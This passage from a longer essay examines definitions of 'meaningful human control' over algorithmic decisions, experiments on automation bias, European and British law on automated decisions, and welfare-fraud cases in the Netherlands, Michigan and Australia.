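2. The people and the software have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's abilities. If the employer and the software mean different things by "creativity", the scores will mislead.
3. People have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibilities.
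4. People who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them, and investigators can trace any outcome back to those decisions.

Under the third property, nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who may overrule every recommendation but merely signs them off has authority but isn't engaged enough to use it. The employer could give the manager more time and training, or hold the manager less responsible and make someone else responsible instead. Without that second person, there would be a gap in responsibility.

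Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider the properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each property comes in degrees, and they leave open how much control a given use requires. Engineers can therefore use the proposal to decide what to work on, but not to determine when a system has enough control.

### Robbins on the three words

Robbins thinks most of this debate is too narrow because it concerns only what operators can do about a machine's outputs. In 2023 he examined the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word to show how many other kinds of control people can lose.

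"Meaningful" may describe the human. Someone without medical training cannot control software that reads X-rays, however much time they have. It may also describe the control. Robbins cites research in which drivers needed 8 to 15 seconds after an alert to understand the traffic, by which time they might already have crashed. Or the phrase may mean control over what is meaningful in life. If software scores how engaged pupils are, children may learn to force a smile for it, in which case the software will have changed what counts as a good pupil.

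Human control can fail because people lack knowledge, as well as because they lack time. Robbins describes what happened to Eyal Weizman, whose organisation investigates war crimes. The United States revoked his permission to travel there without a visa after an algorithm flagged him as a security threat. An official said he did not know what had triggered the flag, and that Weizman would have to supply 15 years of detailed travel history to find out. The official had access to the case and could ask questions, but he lacked the information he needed to judge the flag.

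The word "human" leaves open who should have control. Designers choose what to build and which data to use. Operators may need to overrule the result. The people affected need to know how to protect their interests, as when a cyclist looks for eye contact with a driver before crossing. Governments can ban some uses altogether. Robbins adds that "human" might instead describe the style of control, in which case a machine could have human control if it decided as people do. He reads the tracking condition this way.

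That reading seems uncharitable, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the condition to the whole system, including its people, rules and surroundings. Except when the records contain errors, the bank's overnight program satisfies the condition without doing any moral reasoning, because the staff did that reasoning when they chose the limit.

"Control" could apply at several stages. One is the training data, as in the skin cancer software that Robbins discusses elsewhere. Among 2,436 training images that recorded skin colour, only 10 showed darker skin. A doctor who knows this can give the software's output less weight for a patient with dark skin. An employer can restrict the inputs to a hiring system, for example by excluding applicants' social media posts so that it cannot use signs that a woman plans to have children. People can also restrict the outputs, or decide not to use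 a machine for the task at all.

Robbins does not say which of these meanings is correct, but in his wider argument the choice of what to delegate comes first. More time and training will not help an agency's officers if nobody can verify the output or find out what it was based on. By the time an officer sees the output, other people have chosen the task, the data and the form of the answer. Discussing the Google employees who protested against the company's work on a US military AI project, Robbins similarly argues that someone who operates a finished weapon can refuse to use it but cannot stop others from using it.

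The order is less strict than this suggests. Whether a task is safe to delegate can depend on the checks that follow, as with the biopsy for suspect moles, so a designer has to consider the task and the checks together. But Robbins is right that some tasks are unsafe to delegate whatever checks the designer adds.

### Five purposes for control

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic objects that people ask for meaningful human control without saying what it is for. She distinguishes five purposes and argues that each requires different institutions.

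If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, people should intervene wherever tests show that this reduces errors, and there may be no such cases. Suppose a system flags 1,000 claims as fraudulent and 600 of the flags are right. If an officer rejects 100 flags at random, she removes about 60 correct ones and 40 wrong ones. About 540 of the remaining 900 are right, which is still 60 per cent, so her review has not made the flags more accurate.

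If the purpose of human control is responsibility, the institution needs a clear assignment of duties, and Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary assignment may sometimes be enough. For moral responsibility, the person would probably also need enough explanation to form a justified belief about the output. If the purpose is dignity, a person may have to take the last step before the harm, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. If the purpose is democratic engagement and consent, the people affected must understand the process well enough to accept or challenge it.

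The last purpose Davidovic gives for human control is institutional stability, and the appearance of control may be enough to achieve it. A person in the driving seat might make pedestrians trust a self-driving car without making it safer. Davidovic leaves open whether this is a good reason to have someone there. It would be a bad reason in a welfare office, where claimants might give up an appeal because they believe an officer has already checked their case.

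Her distinctions explain why people can disagree about a reviewer without disagreeing about the facts. One person may call the reviewer useless for catching no errors, while another wants to keep the reviewer because a machine should not accuse anyone. Evidence about error rates could settle the matter for the first person but not the second.

### One benefits officer under each definition

Suppose a welfare agency has trained an opaque model on its past fraud investigations. An officer receives 120 flags in an eight-hour day, so she has four minutes for each. Her screen shows the claimant's name, a score and the word "fraud". If she clicks "approve", the agency stops the payments and sends a letter demanding repayment. To reject a flag, she must write a justification, and her manager asks questions when she rejects too many. The developers built the model to choose files for review and assume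 that officers read them, but the officer assumes that the model has already found evidence.

The officer is in the loop, since nothing happens until she clicks, but she resembles the soldier who presses "fire" on a computer's cue. The system also fails the tracking condition if a claimant who made an honest mistake would get the same letter as one who lied. It fails the tracing condition because the developers, who understand the model, don't expect to answer for the letters, and the officer, who expects to answer for them, misunderstands the model.

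Now suppose the agency changes her job. A flag only means that she receives the file. She has two hours to read it, she contacts the claimant, and she must write down which facts show fraud before any letter goes out. She can close the case without asking anyone.

| Definition | She approves flags | She builds the case herself |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Passes | Passes |
| Article 36's two premises | Fails: she acts on a cue she does not understand | Passes |
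| Roff and Moyes's elements | Fails: she lacks accurate information | Largely passes: the flag is still opaque, but the accusation does not rest on it |
| Tracking | Fails: an honest mistake would not stop the letter | Passes if she looks for innocent explanations |
| Tracing | Fails: nobody has both kinds of understanding | Passes for the accusation, but someone must also answer for whom the model selects |
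| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues's properties | Fails: she has more responsibility than ability | Passes on ability and authority; the model still needs limits and records |
| Robbins's rule on delegation | Fails: an opaque output settles an accusation | Passes if the flag does not influence her verdict |
| Davidovic's purposes | May serve stability; does little for safety or consent | Serves responsibility and consent; safety needs testing |

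The first arrangement would pass the tracing condition if the agency's director knew how the model works, knew that officers have only four minutes, and accepted that the public may blame her for the result. This would not help the claimant. If he asked why the agency had accused him, the director could tell him whom to blame but not what he had done. The condition was designed to close responsibility gaps, so meeting it is not enough when a decision requires an explanation.

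The new arrangement has weaknesses too. If the model mostly selects immigrants, the officer may make a sound decision on every file while fraud by other people goes unnoticed. She may also read each file with suspicion because the model chose it, a concern that experiments on human reviewers support. Neither problem would show in her written reasons.

### Useful openness or vagueness

The officer who approves flags falls short under every definition that requires more than a human presence, so the phrase has some meaning. The definitions differ on arrangements such as the bank's overnight program. The program can qualify as controlled under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, and Robbins accepts it because people wrote the rule. Someone who thinks dignity requires a person to make each decision would reject it. Defining "control" more carefully would not resolve that disagreement,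 because it is about what people owe one another.

The openness of the phrase "meaningful human control" was an advantage for diplomats. Abbink and colleagues note that it was only ever meant as an approach to the problem, not a solution.

If the law requires only "meaningful human control", an agency that buys software can point to the officer who presses the button, and a claimant will have trouble proving that this is not enough. A more useful law would specify who is in control, what they must know, and what they must do before a decision takes effect. For example, it could forbid the agency from demanding money back until an officer has written down the facts that show fraud and the claimant has had a chance to answer them.

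## Whether a human reviewer is enough, in experiments and in law

In February 2020 Eyal Weizman, the war crimes investigator whom an algorithm flagged as a security threat, was about to fly to Miami to open an exhibition by his agency, Forensic Architecture. Two days before the flight, the US embassy in London emailed him that he had lost his visa waiver. The email gave no reason and offered no appeal. In *The algorithm is watching you*, Weizman recalls that when he applied for a visa instead, the interviewing officer could only guess what had triggered the algorithm: people he knew, places he had visited, hotels he had stayed in, or some pattern among these. The officer asked for 15 years of travel history, including who had paid, and said that investigators could work faster if Weizman named any contacts who might have triggered the algorithm. Weizman refused, because his work depends on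 vulnerable people who trust him with sensitive information.

Robbins writes that the company DataRobot developed the algorithm. The Intercept's *Homeland Security Algorithm Revokes U.S. Visa of War Crimes Investigator Eyal Weizman* (2020) supports only the weaker claim that the Department of Homeland Security had paid DataRobot $200,000 in 2018 to test software for picking out high-risk air passengers. Another investigator, Eliot Higgins, suspected that online activists had sent the authorities malicious complaints about Weizman. Weizman's account is the only source for what the officer did and did not know.

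On that account, the flag had stopped the journey before any interview, and the officer had no grounds of his own for a decision. A person handled the case, but the algorithm's output determined the outcome, so the government had delegated the decision. Most reviewers know more about their cases than this officer did, and several experiments have tested how well people use what they know.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

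Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on software that looks for security flaws, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. People make errors of commission when they act on bad advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, an emergency operator who misses a cardiac arrest because the software gave no alert makes an error of omission.

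Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians for errors of commission by asking them to diagnose patients from written case descriptions. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased system lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the advice came with pictures showing which parts of an X-ray the system had relied on, accuracy still fell by about 9 points. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, notes that the explanations did not eliminate the effect. The pictures could have exposed the bias to someone who knew what to look for, but most clinicians evidently did not use them that way.

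Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. The benefits officer in the earlier example could approve a flag with a click but had to write a justification to reject one. The experiment suggests she would let through some errors she would have corrected if both choices had taken the same effort.

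In a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewers often ignored the machine and still absorbed its bias (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for job performance. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much of it to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of system. A "generic" system predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" system left out gender and nationality.

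The researchers then recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals, who chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the systems. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The screen showed a grade for each characteristic, so a user of the generic system could see two minus signs next to "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

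The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without a system, they slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair system, but the generic system made them discriminate against women and Italians. Yet the generic system only weakly influenced each choice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

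This is a difficulty for Robbins, who imagines a lender whose staff see that the software refused someone for her height and neighbourhood, and overturn the refusal. The professionals in the experiment could see that gender was counting against an applicant, had received a warning, and still shifted their choices against women. One could answer that the experiment gave them little reason to resist. They were playing for a few euros, the rules rewarded whoever picked the best performer, and nobody told them that gender was an unacceptable ground. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for guidance on when to overrule a system. A bank that wants its officers to reject bad reasons probably has to tell them which reasons are bad and instruct them to overrule decisions based on those reasons.

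Other experiments found that people accept the advice that suits them. In two of them, with 605 and 904 participants, people assessed a teacher after seeing a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They gave an algorithm's prediction no more weight than a human expert's, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the larger experiment, they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made them more alert to discrimination, but the experiment could not confirm that.

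*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested Dutch police officers with a mock predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change how much they trusted it. An officer who reviews recommendations this way is doing more than rubber-stamping, because she will catch errors that go against her intuition, but she will not catch a bias in the system that matches her own.

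### When review helps

Some of the best evidence for human reviewers comes from real work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate, with the help of the screening tool whose scores researchers compared with hospital injuries. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight, cites this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021).

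The Allegheny staff had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, whereas Weizman's officer had only the flag. Independent information seems to matter more than ease of overruling, since the staff caught errors even though overruling the score took an extra step. However, a single case is not enough to separate the two effects.

*AI Consilium* summarises trials with doctors, which had mixed results. In one randomised trial, doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources. In another, on how to manage patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion first or gave their own first. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI working alone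 in any of these trials. The trials therefore show that AI can help doctors, but they are weak evidence that adding a doctor improves on the AI alone, which is the assumption behind a rule requiring human review. They also measured only the quality of the decisions. A patient who wants someone to explain and answer for a diagnosis might prefer the doctor even if the accuracy were the same.

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people are less likely to rely too heavily on a machine if they have to decide before they see its advice. But people who decide first may then ignore good advice, as in the experiment with deceptive hotel reviews. Deciding first therefore makes most sense where the machine's advice is poor, or where the reviewer must in any case be able to give her own reasons.

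Explanations that are easy to check can reduce over-reliance, as in the studies that Buijsman reviews, but *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that explanations can also increase it. If software alerts a benefits officer that a claimant declared 400 euros less than the income on her payslip, the officer can check the payslip. But if the software gives a fraud score of 0.91, with postcode contributing 0.2, the officer has nothing to look up.

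Reviewers also need time and the authority to disagree. Green told the Financial Times that the people overseeing algorithms are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends telling overseers that they may overrule the system, including cases where it is known to be wrong in their training, and ensuring that overruling it does not harm their careers where managers count the cases they finish. These recommendations are sensible, but few of the experiments above tested them directly.

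An agency could test whether its own reviewers make a difference by secretly adding 20 files in which the machine's flag is plainly wrong, because the payslip shows exactly the income that the claimant declared. If an officer approves 18 of the 20 flags, her review stops only a tenth of such errors. Measuring how often officers agree with the machine is much less informative. If 95 of 100 flags are right, a careful officer will approve about 95, while an officer who checks nothing will approve all 100. The agency would have to repeat the test, because habits change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then gradually returned to their old habits.

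The test needs files for which the right answer is known. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that there is often no such answer. In hiring, for example, the company that built a system and the employer that uses it may have different ideas of fairness. If an overseer accepts the system's ranking, nobody can show that she was unduly influenced, because there is no agreed ranking to compare it with. The same difficulty arises when a guard reviews a camera's reports of "suspicious" travellers.

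### Green on false security

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require, and that by assuming they can, the policies let agencies use faulty or controversial algorithms with an official safeguard that does not work. An agency might hesitate to buy software that accuses people of fraud on its own, but feel comfortable buying it once an officer has to click "approve". When something goes wrong, both the agency and the vendor can say that the officer made the final decision.

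He would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The Allegheny staff are the best evidence against Green's claim about what people can do. Institutional oversight would also miss some errors in individual cases. A public review could establish that a lender's software is accurate and treats men and women alike, and the software would still refuse an applicant whose file lists a car loan she has paid off. Somebody has to look at her file to catch that error. Green's proposal allows for such a person, so these objections narrow his argument but do not defeat it. He is still right that an agency should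 not be allowed to cite its reviewers as a safeguard if it has never checked whether they catch errors.

### Elish on misplaced blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who operate automated systems can get the blame for failures over which they had limited control. The term "moral crumple zone" compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the system.

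One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. It later emerged that clogged filters had been causing trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

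The benefits officer with four minutes per file is in a similar position. If newspapers find that the agency has accused hundreds of innocent people, her name will be on every letter because she approved each accusation, even though her manager set the pace and somebody else chose the model.

Operators are sometimes at fault. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. If nobody could blame her, safety drivers would have less reason to watch the road, which is close to the point that Baum and colleagues make about Herbert. But this only justifies blaming people who had the means to do better. The driver could have looked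 up, whereas blaming the benefits officer would give her a motive to be careful without giving her the payslips or the time to read them. One person's fault also doesn't clear everyone else. The investigators criticised Uber's safety management too, but prosecutors did not charge the company.

### When a score counts as a decision

European limits on automated decisions depend on how much a person is involved. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention,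 give their side and contest the outcome.

The word "solely" seems to let any organisation avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process, which regulators tried early on to prevent. Green quotes guidance under which human involvement must be more than a "token gesture" and does not count if someone has merely "rubberstamped" the result.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The German court that referred the case reported that a low score almost always led to a refusal.

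The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe people no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

This is very close to saying that a machine has made the decision when its output determines the outcome, even if a person signs it. Suppose a credit agency tells a bank that an applicant has a 23 per cent chance of default. If the bank refuses nearly everyone above 20 per cent, the agency has made the decision. If loan officers read the payslips and approve a third of those applicants anyway, the agency may not have made it. The court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on the score, and lenders have an interest in showing that their staff sometimes disagree with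 it. It is also less clear how the ruling applies inside a single organisation, such as a welfare agency that scores claimants and reviews the scores itself, because the gap that concerned the court arose between two companies.

### What the company has to explain

If a decision is automated, the GDPR also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Douglas (2025), who quotes this wording in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, notes that experts disagree about what it requires.

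The Court of Justice answered part of the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because the agency's automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

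The court rejected the long list of numbers that Robbins also considers useless. But the counterfactual it suggested would help the applicant with the paid-off car loan more than it would help April, whose example showed that a true counterfactual can leave the reason unclear. The ruling is more useful to people who want to correct or contest a decision than to people who want to judge the reasons for it.

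The requirement to describe the principles actually applied may be stricter than it looks. Douglas argues that the right to an explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to interpret, because methods such as LIME only approximate a complex model. He would allow full automation only with interpretable models, which is close to the ban on opaque rules that Robbins's argument supports. The court did not go that far, but a company that cannot find out which principles its model applied will struggle to comply.

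### The AI Act and its dates

The right to information about the logic of a decision applies only to automated decisions, so a person whose case received real human attention may not be able to use it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets rules according to how risky an AI system is, covers some of these people. It applies to decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, even if a human was involved. The person can ask what part the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. This comes closer to what Robbins wants than anything in the GDPR, because the elements of the decision are the considerations behind it. An employee who merely approved a flag would find it hard to say what those considerations were.

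Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or reverse their output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes the article's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. This is a modest requirement, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their system might lead them to discriminate, and it still did. For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily traits, the article also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt the police and border authorities.

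Most of this has yet to take effect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, the part of the Act that contains Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use. According to the National Law Review, these uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

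Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the right to an explanation exists only for high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to 2027. An employer who receives a request today could argue that its system does not yet legally count as high-risk. A court might well reject this argument, since it would leave the right with almost nothing to apply to for 16 months, but applicants cannot be sure of winning.

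### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

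The test puts into statute what regulators had said in guidance, and the officer who approves a flag every four minutes would probably fail it. But failing it now has milder consequences. The old article prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, while the new one generally permits them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

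### Where the law and Robbins part

Under European law, as for Robbins, a signature does not prove that a person decided. The two differ on what is wrong with handing a decision over. Article 22 applies to automation of any kind, including the bank's overnight program with its hand-coded limit of 40 per cent. Robbins has no objection to that program, because people chose the limit and can defend it. The bank would still need one of the exceptions in Article 22 to run it, and would have to provide a human on request.

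The law also permits much of what Robbins forbids. Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's payslips, looks at an opaque score of 23 per cent, gives the score some weight and refuses the loan. She has the time and authority to do otherwise, so her involvement is meaningful and the GDPR does not treat the decision as automated. Robbins would ask what the 23 per cent is based on. If neither she nor anyone else can say, part of the case against the applicant consists of considerations that nobody has judged. The EU court has been less tolerant of opaque software in one field, air passenger screening, but it has not imposed a general ban.

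Robbins and the law also differ on timing. Robbins holds that a decision nobody can explain should not be made. The law mostly lets an organisation decide, then gives the person a right to ask why and to have a human look again. That works well for mistakes that someone can find in a file and reverse within days. A British lender, for instance, can let an opaque model refuse a loan overnight and offer a human review the next morning. How much that review helps depends on what the reviewer can find out. No European right bound the US embassy, but a right to human intervention would not have helped Weizman much anyway, because the human who interviewed him asked him what the algorithm had seen.

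## Accusations of fraud

Several welfare agencies have demanded money from claimants and left them to work out for themselves what had counted against them, as Eyal Weizman had to.

To accuse someone of fraud fairly, an agency has to say what the person did. Suppose it accuses a mother of fraud because she declared 100 hours of childcare for March. The agency needs evidence that the figure was false, such as an invoice for 80 hours. It also needs reason to think she knew it was false, since a parent who misreads a form has not committed fraud. It has to hear her answer before it punishes her, because the nursery may have sent her a corrected invoice that the agency has never seen.

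Choosing her file for a check requires much less justification than accusing her of fraud. If mistakes are more common among parents who live far from their nursery, distance is a sensible reason to look at a file. But it is not evidence that she lied, so no official could cite it in a letter accusing her. Robbins's rule would let an opaque model choose files, as it lets one block a bank card, if the check does little harm and an official finds separate reasons before accusing anyone.

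In practice the two steps can merge. An agency may stop payments as soon as it selects a file, or treat a claimant's failure to clear herself as proof of guilt.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the exact amount later. The benefit covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for parents on low incomes, so a demand to repay all of it can ruin them.

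From 2013 to 2019, the benefits office used a "risk classification model" to choose which new or changed claims its staff would check by hand. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the junior finance minister to parliament, explains how the model worked. Staff proposed indicators, such as income, number of children and distance from home to nursery. The model compared thousands of claims that officials had already judged correct or incorrect, and gave most weight to the indicators that best separated the two groups. Every month it gave each claim a score from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.05. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score.

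The officials who checked the claims saw neither the score nor the reason for the selection, although somebody could have told them. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch privacy regulator, describes eight scorecards, obtained from the benefits office, that list the indicators and the points for each. The model was therefore closer to a bank's printed scorecard than to a deep network, although it had a few dozen indicators. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it a black box. It was one for the officials and the parents, but because of how the office used the model, not because of machine learning.

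Hiding the score is defensible, because an official who doesn't know that a claim scored 0.9 can't defer to the number and has to compare the claim with the legal requirements. The benefits office later tested whether its staff had treated these claims more harshly than claims from other checks. The Eerste Kamer's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a report to the Dutch senate, found no sign that they had. The office's own employees did the research, but two outside professors reviewed the design and results.

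The same report shows that the ordinary treatment was harsh. In a sample of 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, officials asked 448 parents for documents, and 221 of them sent nothing or not enough. Only 71 of the 221 got a reminder, as did only 14 of 197 such parents in the comparison group. When the office sent no reminder, it went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. In its letter, the finance ministry admits that the office also cut benefits wrongly when it failed to record documents that parents had sent.

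According to Amnesty International, the office could demand a parent's entire benefit back over a small mistake. A parent who received 12,000 euros, for example, could have to repay all of it if she fell 200 euros short on her own contribution to the nursery. If officials labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than 3,000 euros, the office also assumed, without checking, that she had acted with intent or gross negligence, and she lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

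This presumption of intent is the worst part of the accusation, and it came from a threshold that anyone could read, not from the learned model. A debt of 3,100 euros does not show what a parent knew, but the office used the threshold because it had thousands of requests for instalments to process.

The model's share of the harm was also smaller than accounts of a "racist algorithm" suggest. It selected almost 93,000 claims from just over 80,000 people. These included about 5,500 of the 44,000 people whom the government eventually recognised as victims and compensated, or roughly one in eight. Others came under suspicion in different ways, for example through a team that investigated childcare agencies for organised fraud.

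The errors came to light slowly. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the tax authority for treating 232 families with disproportionate harshness. After a tip-off that year, the privacy regulator asked whether the tax authority used nationality to select claims. The tax authority said no, and corrected its answer only in 2019. The affair became widely known in 2018, and in 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented.

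The number of victims is now in doubt too. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources say that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. The government had accepted them because it assumed that the tax authority had stopped their benefit without sending a letter, and so without giving them a chance to respond. Records suggest that many did get letters. The finance ministry said that nobody can know the number without reassessing every file. If the sources are right, the model selected about a quarter of the real victims rather than an eighth, and most of the harm still had other causes.

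The mistake has been expensive. Parents received an average of about 40,400 euros each after a full assessment (Eerste Kamer, 2026), and the state's liability may also grow. The children of one victim sued, and a court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. Three members of parliament have put questions to the government about the ruling, which was published on 25 November 2026, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

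### Michigan's automatic findings

Dutch officials at least looked at the claims, but in October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed unemployment claims and issued findings of fraud with no official deciding the case. The state had reason to want savings. The Ford School (2024), a public policy school at the University of Michigan, notes that the recession had pushed unemployment above 15 per cent and that the state's unemployment agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion dollars.

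Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of these cases and found that 93 per cent of the fraud findings were wrong. Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) puts the number of reviewed cases at 22,000, which would mean about 20,500 false accusations in that group alone. Route Fifty attributes the review to the state's Auditor General, while WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) calls it internal. The state has acknowledged wrongly accusing at least 20,000 people and perhaps as many as 40,000, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

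The penalty was four times the alleged fraud, on top of the money itself, so someone accused of taking 1,000 dollars could owe 5,000. Accused people had 30 days to contest the finding, after which the state could take the money from their wages or tax refunds. But Michigan Public (2016) reported that the Auditor General had found that many never received a notice, and that only 8 per cent of the findings that people appealed were upheld. The 8 per cent alone would prove little, because innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, but together with the review it is strong evidence against the system.

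An official could easily have discovered this error rate by reading 100 of the findings before the letters went out, because more than 80 would probably have been wrong. The state continued making accusations for almost two years, while its fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million. The Dutch tax authority had a similar incentive, because it had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection.

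Learning what had gone wrong took much longer. When the state's Supreme Court revived one of the victims' lawsuits, Gongwer, a political news service, wrote that the state had never really said whether the system had malfunctioned or had worked as designed with badly chosen settings. A lawyer for the victims told Michigan Public (2020) that the false findings were a feature of the system and "not a glitch". In 2022 the Supreme Court let the victims seek damages (Michigan Radio, *State Supreme Court says victims of jobless benefits system failure can seek*, 2022), and a settlement followed almost nine years after the lawsuit began. Michigan has since turned to AI for help with applications for food aid, and Route Fifty reports that critics are comparing this with MiDAS.

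### Australia's averaged incomes

People could understand the rule behind Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, without a lawsuit. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's fortnights. If the result was higher than the income the person had declared while on benefits, the scheme calculated a debt.

Suppose a student earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or half the year. She then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, truthfully declaring that she earns nothing. To keep the sums simple, assume the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar above 300 that she earns that fortnight.

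Her income for the year: 13 × 2,000 = 26,000

Averaged income: 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 a fortnight

Reduction at that income: 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = 350 a fortnight

Alleged overpayment: 13 × 350 = 4,550

She owes nothing, because she had no income in any fortnight when she claimed. The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work.

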